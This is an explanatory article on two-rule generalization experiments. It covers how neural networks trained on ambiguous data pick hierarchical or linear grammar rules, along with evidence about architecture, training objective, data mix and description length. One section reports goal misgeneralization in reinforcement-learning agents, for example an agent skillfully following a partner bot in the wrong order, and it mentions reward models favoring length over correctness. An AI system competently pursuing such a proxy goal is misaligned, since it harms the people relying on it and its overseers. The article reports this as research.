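# Which Generalization Models Choose When Training Data Fit Several Rules

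## How two-rule experiments work

A two-rule experiment tests which of two rules a machine-learning model has learned. Researchers train the model on examples that both rules explain equally well, then check which rule it follows on cases where the two give different answers. Linguists and computer scientists use the design to study how a learner could acquire grammar from limited evidence. AI safety researchers use similar experiments because a system that has learned the wrong rule can appear to work correctly until its circumstances change.

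Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) illustrate this in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* with a made-up word. Somebody shows a learner a blue triangle and calls it a *blick*. The word might mean "triangle" or "blue thing". A learner that leans toward shapes will call a red triangle a blick, while one that leans toward colors will use the word for a blue square. This tendency to prefer some rules over others when the data fit more than one is called an inductive bias.

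The intended rule is the one the experiment's designer has in mind. A competing rule is any other rule that fits the training data equally well. The two rules give the same answer on an ambiguous example and different answers on a counterexample, which many papers call a disambiguating example. A counterexample's label follows the intended rule.

Most of the learners in these experiments are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The weights start at random values and the examples usually arrive in random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. Language models are normally trained first at length on general text (pretraining) and then more briefly on a chosen task (fine-tuning). Some experimenters skip pretraining and train a small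 network from random weights, so that knowledge from earlier text cannot explain the outcome.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. In a game, the reward can come from the score. Conversation has no score, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score responses by learning from human comparisons or ratings, and they use its scores as the reward.

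### Turning a statement into a question

English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb (*will*, *can*, *does*) to the front. "The dogs will run" becomes "Will the dogs run?" A learner who has seen only pairs like this one could have learned either of two rules: move the main verb's auxiliary, or move the first auxiliary in the sentence. The sentence has only one auxiliary, so both rules move the same word.

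Moving the main auxiliary and moving the first auxiliary produce different questions only when the subject contains a clause with its own auxiliary. For "The dogs that can't bark will run," moving the main auxiliary gives "Will the dogs that can't bark run?", while moving the first gives "Can't the dogs that bark will run?", which is ungrammatical. A longer sentence doesn't necessarily separate the rules. "The dogs will chase the cat that can't climb" has two auxiliaries, but the main one comes first, so both rules give "Will the dogs chase the cat that can't climb?"

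Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely if ever hear questions of this last kind, yet all learn the main-verb rule, so they must be born with a constraint that favors it. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and some dispute its premise about what children hear. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, tested the argument on neural networks that had no such constraint built in.

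The researchers generated sentences from an artificial fragment of English with 66 words. A marker at the end of each sentence signaled whether to copy it or turn it into a question. The sentences came in three types: without a relative clause, with one on the object, and with one on the subject. The 120,000 training sentences covered five of the six combinations of task and sentence type. The researchers held back questions formed from sentences with a relative clause on the subject, the only combination that contains counterexamples.

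The copying task is necessary because it is the only part of training that includes subjects with a clause attached. Without it, the networks could reasonably have treated such subjects as impossible, and a bad answer would then reveal little about which rule they had chosen.

The evaluation used 10,000 new sentences from the five familiar combinations and 10,000 from the withheld one. The withheld sentences are out of distribution, meaning they come from a different range of cases than the training data. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) gives the scores to expect in this kind of test. A model that follows the intended rule gets 100% on both sets, while one that follows the competing rule gets 100% on the ambiguous set and 0% on the counterexamples.

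Real scores are harder to interpret, because a network that has to write a whole sentence also drops words, repeats them or swaps similar ones. In the 2018 experiment, even the best design got only about 13% of the withheld questions exactly right, so McCoy and colleagues graded only the first word. In the example of the dogs that can't bark, an opening "will" points to the main-verb rule and an opening "can't" to the other. This works only if the two auxiliaries differ, which rules out sentences like "The dogs that will bark will run." The researchers also excluded sentences in which a mismatch between singular and plural would have revealed the answer. In their 2020 follow-up, most designs opened with one of the two candidate auxiliaries over 98% of the time, so a low score can fairly be read as a high rate of the competing rule.

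Grading one word can be misleading because forming a question takes two steps, putting an auxiliary at the front and deleting it from its old place. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) compares six candidate questions for each statement, combining each choice of auxiliary to front (first or main) with each choice of auxiliary to delete (first, main or neither). Some networks most often preferred to front the first auxiliary and delete the main one, which fits neither rule. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) avoids the problem by not having models write sentences and asking them only whether a verb agrees with its subject.

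### The four-cell grid

Many tasks call for a yes/no judgment. In these tasks, each rule depends on whether a feature is present or absent, so two features make four kinds of input. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) arranges its data this way, and the same arrangement applies easily to human feedback. For example, a developer might want a model to favor correct answers, but in the rated examples every correct answer happens to be long and every wrong one short.

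| Cell | Answer | Verdict under "correct" | Verdict under "long" | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | Correct and long | Good | Good | Training |
| Neither feature | Wrong and short | Bad | Bad | Training |
| Intended feature only | Correct and short | Good | Bad | Testing |
| Competing feature only | Wrong and long | Bad | Good | Testing; sometimes a small share of training |

Training needs both ambiguous cells, long correct answers and short wrong ones, because a model that saw only long correct answers could score perfectly by approving everything. Testing needs both short correct answers and long wrong ones. A model that had learned "good if correct or long" would rate the short correct answers properly and misjudge only the long wrong ones, so a test with only short correct answers would miss the mistake.

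Cruz and colleagues filled the grid with prompts for GPT-2, a small, older language model that they fine-tuned by reinforcement learning to continue film reviews. In one version, each prompt opened with a rating out of ten. The intended feature was a rating above six, and the competing feature was the word "review" in front of the rating. The model earned reward for positive text when the rating was above six and for negative text otherwise, as scored by a separate sentiment classifier. A share *p* of the training prompts had the competing feature alone, and the rest were split evenly between "both" and "neither". At *p* = 0 the training data are fully ambiguous, and raising *p* adds counterexamples. Training never included prompts with the intended feature alone, so these were new to the model at test time.

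The same logic works without changing any weights. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, put 16 labeled examples into a language model's prompt, for instance reviews whose labels fit both their sentiment and their length, and then asked for labels on 1,200 test items where the two disagreed. For a rule *h* and a model's labels *f*, they computed the share of test items on which the model sides with the rule:

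$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)]$$

When there are only two possible labels and the two rules always disagree, a model's accuracies under each rule add up to 1, and 0.5 means the model favors neither rule. The accuracies may not add up to 1 for a network that writes sentences, because it can give an answer that matches neither rule, as the six-question comparison showed.

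An average of 0.5 can also come from training runs with very different scores. In the 2020 question-formation experiments, copies of one network design that differed only in random seed scored from 0.17 to 0.90 on the counterexamples. Because this variation makes a single run unreliable, McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of each design.

The design is still in use. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trains models on prompts in which particular tokens (words or pieces of words) always fill the same roles, then swaps those roles at test time. The swap should make a model fail if it relies on the tokens, but should not affect a model that has learned the abstract rule.

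### Preference for the wrong rule, or plain inability

A model may score low on counterexamples either because it learned the competing rule or because it cannot handle the new inputs under any rule. A low score shows a preference for the competing rule only if the model could have followed either rule.

The simplest check that a model has learned the task is its accuracy on new ambiguous examples. In the 2020 experiments, one of the older network designs wrote almost no test sentences correctly, mostly because it confused words of the same part of speech, so McCoy and colleagues disregarded its behavior on the counterexamples as uninformative. Passing this check shows only that the model can do the task on familiar material, and counterexamples are often unfamiliar in more than one respect.

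In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to sort sentences by labels that fit both a grammatical feature (such as a main verb ending in "-ing") and a surface feature (such as the presence of "the"). They first trained each version on each feature alone. If a version scored below 0.7 on one of these control tasks, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, they dropped its results for every pairing that involved that feature. They built the counterexamples, in which the two features conflict, from different sentence templates than the training data. Because a model might fail on the new templates themselves, they also included ambiguous sentences built from those templates. A model that labels these correctly but gets the counterexamples wrong has a preference for the surface feature.

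Another approach is to look inside the network. In the 2018 experiment, McCoy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify a sentence's main auxiliary from the network's internal encoding of the sentence. This worked well for most designs, even when the network went on to move the first auxiliary, so these networks encoded the main auxiliary but had learned a different rule. For one design, the classifiers did barely better than chance, which suggests that the network was unable to learn the rule that moves the main auxiliary. This evidence is not conclusive, because a classifier may find information that the rest of the network cannot use.

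A model's wrong answers are sometimes enough to show which rule it learned. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) tested models on turning statements into negative ones, where the competing rule attaches "not" to the first verb. The models had near-perfect accuracy on ambiguous sentences and near-zero accuracy on counterexamples. The near-zero score alone could mean the models were confused, but they overwhelmingly put "not" where the competing rule would, which confused models would be unlikely to do.

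*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) draws the same distinction for systems that act. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one, as when a game-playing agent runs skillfully past the coin it was supposed to collect. The goal it pursues is called a proxy goal. It is a competing rule that earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. An agent that gets stuck or acts at random shows a capability failure.

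To make "keeps its skills" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's recorded path τ. Either the agent was pursuing some reward function *R*, or it was a "device" *d* that carries out a fixed policy without aiming at anything. Weights η, set in advance, express how plausible each reward function and each device is:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

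Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the new environment is low and, on average, p_agt exceeds p_dev. The paper tested this definition on a small grid maze. A policy that kept walking to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while one that had memorized a single route and got lost from a new starting point had a probability of 0.07. The calculation requires a list of every goal the agent might have, which the paper acknowledges is easy in a small maze but soon becomes unworkable in anything larger. For its larger games, the paper counted outcomes instead.

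*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the model must also be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it there. An agent that competently goes to the wrong place, and could not learn to find the right one without starting over, meets the earlier definition but not this one. "Goal" here describes behavior, and does not require that the model represent a goal internally or want anything.

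Their running example shows both failures. An agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order while a partner bot demonstrated the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a capability failure. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it past every obstacle and ended up with less reward than if it had done nothing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a planning system with a better model of its surroundings makes fewer incompetent mistakes, but also pursues the wrong goal more competently if it has one.

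Two-rule experiments use feedback that is correct on every training example, so errors in the feedback can't explain which rule the model learns. If raters marked long wrong answers as good, a model that favored length would be doing what they rewarded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls that problem goal misspecification and notes that it can occur together with goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns an unintended goal despite correct feedback.

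Researchers have offered five explanations for which rule a model learns: the learner's design, the mix of training examples, how easily the model can detect each feature, the candidate rules that pretraining supplies, and reward, which selects whatever scores well. More than one can apply to the same model.

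## The view that the learner's design decides

The oldest explanation for why a learner picks one of two rules is the learner's design, meaning its architecture (how the parts of the network connect), its training objective (what training scores it on) and the length of its training. If the training examples fit both rules equally well, they can't explain the choice, so the design must. On this view, a researcher can measure a design's preference once, in a small laboratory task, and expect the same preference whenever that design is trained on ambiguous data.

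Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus is an example of this view, since it attributes children's choice of the main-verb rule to something they are born with. Linguists call that rule hierarchical because it depends on how words group into phrases, and they call the first-auxiliary rule linear because it depends only on word order. In the strong version of the argument, children are born unable to consider linear rules, while in a milder version they only lean toward hierarchical ones. If a neural network that is free to learn linear rules learns the hierarchical one anyway, the strong version fails, because a built-in prohibition isn't necessary.

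The milder version of this view, that a preference always reflects the learner to some degree, is hard to dispute. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, point out that for any training set, someone could contrive a learning algorithm that ignores every hint in it. They ask whether a reasonably simple design, with few assumptions about the task, can arrive at the hierarchical rule.

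### Recurrent networks and trees

The 2018 experiment by McCoy and colleagues used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal state after each word. One network read the statement and another wrote the question. The researchers tested three kinds of recurrent unit, the component that updates the state: the simple recurrent network (SRN), the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory (LSTM). They tested each with and without attention, which lets the writing network use the reading network's state after every word instead of only its final state.

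Of these six designs, only the GRU with attention consistently opened its questions with the main auxiliary. The GRU without attention opened with the first auxiliary nearly every time, and so did most LSTMs. The result for the GRU with attention counts against the strong version of Chomsky's argument, though the researchers noted that people could still have an innate constraint even if they don't strictly need one.

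The successful design had not learned the whole rule, however. The researchers could interpret 65% of its questions as one auxiliary fronted and at most one deleted. In only 3% of its output did it front the main auxiliary and delete it from its old place. In another 21%, it fronted the main auxiliary and deleted nothing ("could his newt who can giggle could swim"), a mistake that children also make. Most often, in 24% of its output, it fronted the main auxiliary and deleted the other one, a mistake that researchers have never observed in children.

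A network might also score well on forming questions for reasons unrelated to hierarchy, so in 2020 McCoy and colleagues added a second task, tense reinflection, which turns a past-tense sentence into the present. For "my zebra by the yaks swam", the hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject ("swims"), while the linear rule makes it agree with the most recent noun ("swim"). A general preference for hierarchical rules should show up in both tasks.

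No network that processed sentences word by word favored the hierarchical rule on both tasks. On question formation, the GRU with one type of attention chose the main auxiliary 78% of the time and the SRN with another type chose it 64% of the time, while the other designs that had learned the task chose it less than half the time. On tense, all the word-by-word designs that had learned the task followed the hierarchical rule 5% of the time or less.

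The exception was a network that follows a parse tree supplied with each sentence, combining neighboring words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases rather than reading left to right. It writes its output by the reverse process. It scored 99% on question formation and 94% on tense, and it got 69% of the withheld questions exactly right, while the other designs got almost none.

McCoy and colleagues tested what this success depended on. When they gave the same network uniformly branching trees instead of correct ones, it scored 5% and 7% on the two tasks. A GRU given the correct parse as brackets in the text scored 35% and 0%, and an LSTM variant built to form its own implicit trees scored 5% on both. The tree-based network's success therefore depended on having the correct tree built into the order of its computation. When the training data supported only the linear first-auxiliary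 rule, the network learned that rule perfectly, so its design favored hierarchical rules without preventing it from learning linear ones.

Small design details also changed the results. A GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, while part of an LSTM's memory has no limit, which makes it easier for the LSTM to count words and so to track linear position. Adding a limit to the LSTM raised its question-formation score from 5% to 43%, and removing the GRU's limit lowered its score from 78% to 54%. This supports the view that design matters, though few people would have predicted that a numerical limit would affect grammar.

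McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like syntax may require syntactic structure in the learner. Their tree-shaped network received correct parses. Children don't receive parses, so the researchers suggested that children might first work out the trees from other sources, such as intonation or meaning.

### Transformers and the length of training

Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, use attention in each layer to let every word draw directly on other words, instead of passing a state along the sentence. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) compared transformers and recurrent networks on the same tasks, with ten random seeds each. On question formation, the transformers' median score was 0.03%, with almost no variation between seeds, while the best recurrent design, a GRU, reached 32.9%.

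On a task about words like "himself", transformers again followed the linear rule. Given "The boy by the king sees himself", they took "himself" to refer to the king, the nearest noun before the verb. LSTMs without attention chose the boy more often, with a median of 65.8%. The transformers were the most accurate models on new ambiguous examples. The paper concluded that the grammatical skill of large transformers probably comes from their enormous training sets rather than their architecture.

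Two years later, longer training overturned this result. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained transformers on the same question and tense data for 300,000 steps. Earlier researchers had ended training once accuracy on ambiguous examples stopped improving, a standard practice called early stopping. At that point, Murty and colleagues' models also scored poorly on the counterexamples, averaging below 40% for questions and below 50% for tense. With further training, the averages rose to nearly 90% and nearly 80%, and several runs became almost perfect. *Grokking* is generalization that arrives long after a model has mastered its training task.

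Model depth also mattered. Murty and colleagues trained models with 2 to 10 layers and counted how many of ten runs at each depth eventually passed 80%. Most runs succeeded at intermediate depths, while the shallowest and deepest models rarely or never did. Earlier studies had used transformers with one to three layers or with twelve.

The researchers also looked for internal properties that distinguished the depths that worked. A score for how closely a model's computation resembles a tree did this and was highest at the best depth, but weight size and attention sparsity did not. Even the models that failed had internal trees close to the correct parses, so they encoded the structure without using it to form questions. The 2018 recurrent networks had a similar gap between what they encoded and what they did.

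### What training asks the model to predict

Murty and colleagues had also changed the training objective, though their paper did not single this out. Earlier studies trained models only to write the answer, while theirs trained models to predict every word of both the statement and the question, as language models do. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this change was responsible for Murty and colleagues' results.

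They used five tasks, each with ambiguous training data: forming questions in English, forming them in German, changing tense, turning active sentences into passive ones, and a simpler agreement task they devised. For passives, the hierarchical rule moves the object to the front and the linear rule moves the second noun. The two rules agree on "some tyrannosaurus entertained your quail", but not on "the zebra upon the yak confused your orangutans", where the second noun is "yak". In the agreement task, the model only has to continue a phrase such as "my zebra by the yaks" with "swims" or "swim".

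The five training objectives differ in which words count toward the score. One example consists of the statement "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait", a marker showing that a question should follow, and the question itself, which total 21 items including punctuation.

| Objective | What the model must predict |
|---|---|
| Language modeling | All 21 items, each from those before it |
| Sequence-to-sequence | The 10 items of the question, with one network reading and another writing |
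| Prefix language modeling | The same 10 items, in a single network |
| Classification | Only which of four auxiliaries opens the question |
| Fill in the blank | Only the auxiliaries, at the places where one could stand |

Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers of 12 to 25 million parameters from scratch, mostly for 300,000 steps, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Nearly all models were close to perfect on new ambiguous examples. Language modeling was the only training objective that also produced high scores on the counterexamples in all five tasks, about 75% for English questions and for tense and higher for the other three. Models trained with other objectives occasionally did well on one task but failed on the rest.

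The researchers varied depth, width and the number of attention heads to see whether the other objectives could match full language modeling on English questions. The best result was 60%, from a 12-layer model trained with prefix language modeling. Prefix language modeling did match full language modeling on German questions and passives in some configurations, so predicting the input words may not always be necessary.

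Sequence-to-sequence models still failed on English questions after 300,000 steps, so early stopping can't be the only reason the 2021 transformers failed. Murty and colleagues' language models scored below 40% when stopped early, so the training objective can't be the only reason either. In these experiments, models scored high only when they were trained as language models and for long enough. The 2020 study had trained GRUs with the sequence-to-sequence objective. When Ahuja and colleagues trained a GRU as a language model instead, it learned the hierarchical rule for questions without being given any trees.

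They then studied what happens inside a model before its behavior changes by switching off selected attention heads, the separate units that perform attention, without changing the weights. One model scored 30% on the counterexamples after 15,000 steps. With one set of heads removed it scored 100%, and with another set removed it scored 0% but still got every ambiguous example right. The part that followed the linear rule became detectable at around 6,000 steps and the hierarchical part at around 9,000, and both remained for the rest of training. A model that scores 75% may therefore contain both rules and usually follow one, so one score may not be enough to identify a design's preference. It is still unexplained why the hierarchical part takes so long to dominate.

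### Short grammars and close fit

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the linear rule, "move the first auxiliary", is simpler than "move the main verb's auxiliary" only when the task is to pick one auxiliary. A language model has to predict every word, and a hierarchical description of the whole sentence may be shorter for that task. This could explain why a model would learn the main-verb rule more easily.

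To test this they treated each rule as a grammar *G* that could have generated the data *D*, and compared the grammars by Bayes' rule, following a method that Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier had used in 2011 on the speech that children hear:

$$p(G \mid D) \propto p(D \mid G)\; p(G)$$

The prior, *p*(*G*), is higher for simpler grammars. In the main version of the calculation, every additional category or rule at least halves the prior. The likelihood, *p*(*D* | *G*), is higher for grammars that make the observed sentences probable and give little probability to others. Taking negative logarithms turns the product of the two into a sum, the length of the grammar plus the length of the data once the grammar is known, and the best grammar has the smallest sum.

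A small invented language shows the trade-off. A noun phrase has one of two shapes, "the zebra" or "the zebra by the yak". A sentence is a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, so there are four sentence patterns, with 32 words in all. Suppose each symbol in a grammar takes 3 bits to encode. A phrase grammar describes the two shapes once and uses them on both sides of the verb, which takes 10 symbols (3 for the sentence, 2 for the short shape and 5 for the long one). A chain grammar has no reusable phrases, so it describes both shapes before the verb and again after it, which takes 15 symbols. A list of the four patterns takes 32. An anything-goes grammar allows any of the four word types, or the end of the sentence, at every point, and takes only 5.

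The phrase grammar, the chain grammar and the list all produce exactly the four patterns. Specifying one of the four patterns takes 2 bits, so encoding the four sentences takes 8 bits. With the anything-goes grammar, the encoding must specify 36 choices (32 words and 4 sentence endings) among five options, at about 2.3 bits each.

| Grammar | Grammar cost (bits) | Data cost (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
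| Phrase | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| Chain | 45 | 8 | 53 |
| List | 96 | 8 | 104 |
| Anything goes | 15 | 84 | 99 |

The phrase grammar does best because it describes the noun phrase only once. Its advantage grows with more shapes, since the chain grammar must describe each new shape twice and the list needs an entry for every new combination.

Ahuja and colleagues did the full calculation on their agreement task for four grammars: a hierarchical one, a linear one in which verbs agree with the most recent noun, a list, and one that allows anything. They built one training set from 120 sentence patterns and another from 12. The figures below are their negative log-probabilities, so lower is better.

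| Grammar | Grammar cost, 120 patterns | Data cost, 120 patterns | Total, 120 patterns | Total, 12 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 367 | 639 | 1,006 | 203 |
| Linear | 619 | 616 | 1,235 | 220 |
| List | 4,567 | 574 | 5,141 | 311 |
| Anything goes | 58 | 2,297 | 2,355 | 172 |

With 120 patterns, the linear grammar fits the data slightly better than the hierarchical one, but it scores worse overall because it needs 63 rules and the hierarchical grammar needs only 38. With 12 patterns, there is so little data to explain that a grammar allowing any sequence scores best.

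Transformers trained as language models on the varied set made the main verb agree with its subject almost every time. Those trained on the small set did so about half the time, so they favored neither rule, and changing the depth from 2 to 12 layers didn't raise that rate.

The match is encouraging, but it rests on two training sets and one task, and Ahuja and colleagues describe it as a correlation. They don't claim that transformers compute anything like these totals. Still, the hierarchical grammar ranked above the linear one at every complexity penalty they tried. The account also gives the data a larger role than a pure design view allows, because the architecture and objective stayed the same and only the variety of sentences differed.

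### Designs that build the preference in

If the learner's design sets the preference, an engineer should be able to choose the preference by changing the design. DuSell and Cotterell tried this by giving a network a stack, a form of memory in which the last item stored is the first to come out. Programs that parse sentences use stacks to remember which phrases are still open. In "The salamanders who do sleep don't amuse my newt", the network can store the unfinished main clause on the stack while it processes "who do sleep", and then return to the main clause.

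The researchers replaced ordinary attention with a stack in one or two layers of a small transformer. The network learns what to store and when to retrieve it without being given parse trees. One version of the stack, which they call nondeterministic, tracks many possible sequences of storing and retrieving at once, so the network doesn't have to commit to one parse as it reads. They trained every model as a language model with early stopping, and kept all of them at about 200,000 parameters.

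On English question formation, the transformer with one nondeterministic stack layer gave the exact hierarchical question an average probability of 32% and the exact linear one 2%. The plain transformer gave them 0.5% and 11%. The two models differed less on the first word, 73% against 65%. The stack model varied widely across its five runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points on the exact question.

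The advantage varied by task. On tense, the stack raised the hierarchical score from 15% to 48%, but the linear rule remained slightly ahead. On passives, no model produced the exact hierarchical sentence with any noticeable probability. A model with a simpler kind of stack scored lower than the plain transformer on the first word of English questions. Still, with ordinary text and ordinary training times, the nondeterministic stack achieved what had previously required parse trees or very long training.

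A stricter approach removes the competing rule from the options. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that solve problems in steps. A standard model writes every step into one long text and can see all of it. A recursive model starts a blank text for each subproblem, solves it there and passes back only the answer.

Their theory uses the same idea of description length. They imagine a learner that always picks the shortest rule consistent with its training data. If the intended rule takes |*f*\*| bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error on new examples from the same distribution is at most

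$$\frac{|f^*|\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of training examples. For a rule of 100 bits, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.7%. The learner might have picked a different and shorter rule, though, and the bound would hold just the same, because it covers only cases like the training ones. Suppose the result of an inner step happens to equal the final answer throughout training. Then "copy that number" is a shorter rule than doing the calculation, and it fails once the coincidence ends.

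The recursive model can't learn to copy a number that is never in its input. Yang and colleagues report that standard models collapsed on problems only modestly longer than those in training, while recursive models stayed accurate on much longer ones. With enough data, the standard models matched the recursive ones on problems like those in training. Hiding context in this way is closer to Chomsky's strong version than using tree-shaped networks is, because those networks could still learn a linear rule. It also requires the designer to know beforehand which information is irrelevant.

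### How far small models carry

In these studies, a learner's preference often changed with its settings. Changing the number of layers, the training time or the objective could turn a linear learner into a hierarchical one. McCoy and colleagues found that the learning rate and the size of the network's internal state could also change the outcome. DuSell and Cotterell generally got weaker hierarchical behavior when they switched to a common variant of their optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. A measured preference therefore applies only to the configuration tested, and even runs of one configuration can differ because of their random seeds.

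The networks were also tiny compared with language models in general use, which have billions of parameters. The plain and stack-augmented transformers of 2025 had about 200,000, and Ahuja and colleagues' main models had at most 25 million. The researchers trained them from scratch on artificial sentences, with only 75 different words in the 2020 data. Training from scratch isolates the effect of the design but makes it hard to say what the results imply for models pretrained on a large part of the internet.

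The studies are also not fully independent. Murty and colleagues, Ahuja and colleagues, and DuSell and Cotterell all reused the English question data from 2020, so a quirk in those sentences would affect all three. DuSell and Cotterell found a quirk in another dataset, a German passive task, and left it out of their main results because its training data were not really ambiguous. The second noun always had accusative case in training and dative case in the counterexamples, so a model could avoid the linear rule without having learned the hierarchical one.

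## The view that the mix of training examples decides

On the view that the data decide, a network has no fixed preference to measure. The mix of its training examples determines which rule it learns, even if none of them contradicts the competing rule. In Ahuja and colleagues' agreement task, the variety of the training sentences determined whether the same transformers favored the hierarchical rule.

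### Clauses in the middle of a sentence

Qin and colleagues tested this on English question formation. As in the 2018 experiment, the training data combined statements to copy with questions to form, and all the questions fit both rules. Copying a statement doesn't involve moving an auxiliary, so the statements can't contradict the rule "move the first auxiliary".

The researchers sorted the statements by the position of the relative clause. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the clause comes at the end (right-branching). In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", it separates the subject from its verb (center embedding).

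Qin and colleagues trained the same small transformer on three versions of the data: questions alone, questions with right-branching statements, and questions with center-embedded statements. They used 50 random seeds for each. Every model had perfect accuracy on new ambiguous examples. No model learned the hierarchical rule without center-embedded statements. When all the copied statements were center-embedded, the models strongly favored that rule.

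The likely reason is that a language model has to predict every word, including those in the statements it copies. In a right-branching sentence the verb directly follows its subject, so the previous word or two are enough to predict its form. In the center-embedded example, the model has to keep track of "unicorn" through "who doesn't sing" to predict "does" rather than "do". Qin and colleagues argue that a tree handles several subjects and verbs more efficiently than a record of word sequences does. The copied statements thus contain evidence that English grammar depends on phrases, and the models extended this to questions, even though the statements contain no evidence about questions.

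In the tense task, the researchers could put center-embedded sentences into the ambiguous examples, because both rules agree whenever the subject and the nearest noun are both singular or both plural. They varied the center-embedded share from 5% to 95%. At 5%, most runs scored below chance on right-branching counterexamples, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here". By 50%, most runs followed the hierarchical rule on both right-branching and center-embedded counterexamples.

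Small shares of the training examples had large effects on which rule models learned. In the question task, Qin and colleagues held the numbers fixed at 50,000 questions and 50,000 copied statements and changed only the kinds of statement.

| Copied statements | Result on counterexamples |
|---|---|
| All center-embedded | Strong preference for the hierarchical rule |
| 99% center-embedded, 1% right-branching | Hierarchical rule much less likely |
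| 1% center-embedded, 99% right-branching | 0%, the linear rule in every run |
| All right-branching | About 25%, the level of guessing |

A model that picks at random among the four auxiliaries would score 25%, so that score does not show a preference for the linear rule. These models had never seen a clause attached to a subject and apparently could not handle one under either rule. Adding 500 center-embedded statements was enough to make such subjects familiar, and the models then applied the linear rule to them. Models therefore need center-embedded sentences to learn either rule in this task, and the share of these sentences affects which rule they learn.

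### Variety and memorization

The number of different sentence structures also matters. Qin and colleagues define a dataset's diversity as the number of distinct syntax trees in it. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same syntax tree, so together they count as one. The researchers kept all 50,000 copied statements center-embedded and varied only the number of trees.

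To see whether a run had settled on a rule, they measured its accuracy on counterexamples every 2,000 steps and computed its total variation, the average change between one measurement and the next:

$$TV = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \left|\text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1}\right|$$

Here Acc is the accuracy at checkpoint *t*, and *T* is the set of checkpoints, about 150 in a run of 300,000 steps. The total variation is about 0.007 for a run that climbs once from 0% to 100% and stays there, and 0.6 for a run that swings between 20% and 80% at every checkpoint.

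With fewer than five trees, training was stable but the models didn't commit to a rule, which the researchers defined as ending with accuracy above 95% or below 5%. These models had memorized particular structures. Models that had copied statements with only one tree followed the hierarchical rule on sentences with the same or a similar structure and guessed on very different ones. With 5 to 20 trees, accuracy swung widely during training. With 50 or more, runs reliably committed to the hierarchical rule.

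The researchers then started from the mix that produces the linear rule, with 99% right-branching statements, and varied how diverse the trees were in the remaining 1%. Again the models memorized at low diversity and became unstable at intermediate diversity, but this time they settled on the linear rule at high diversity. Diversity made the models more likely to learn a general rule, but it didn't make that rule more likely to be the intended one.

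Qin and colleagues' results also suggest why hierarchical behavior can appear so late in training, which Ahuja and colleagues' study of attention heads did not explain. On the original question data, every run fell to 0% on the counterexamples by the time its training loss leveled off, and some began to climb only afterwards. Qin and colleagues attribute the delay to competition between the two kinds of statement. Without that competition, models learned one rule or the other right away.

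### Speech to children, and pictures

The artificial datasets let researchers set the share of each sentence type. *How poor is the stimulus?* instead trained LSTMs and transformers on transcripts of speech that children hear, taken from the CHILDES database. The training data had about 8.5 million words, near the low end of the 10 to 33 million that an American child hears by age three. Its sentences average 5 words, compared with 25 in Wikipedia.

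The models learned the transcripts well, predicting new text better than a strong baseline that uses only the previous four words. But when the researchers compared the six candidate questions for each statement, the LSTMs preferred a fully hierarchical one only 26% of the time and the transformers only 27%. These figures include questions that front the main auxiliary but also leave it in its old place.

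In a second experiment, the researchers trained models to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs derived from the transcripts. On new questions of the same kind, the models chose the right first word almost every time. On counterexamples, both the LSTMs and the transformers were closer to the linear rule than to the hierarchical one. Training them first to predict words across the whole collection made the LSTMs slightly more hierarchical and the transformers less so. For some pairs of auxiliaries, the models usually began the question with the same auxiliary wherever it stood in the statement, which fits neither rule.

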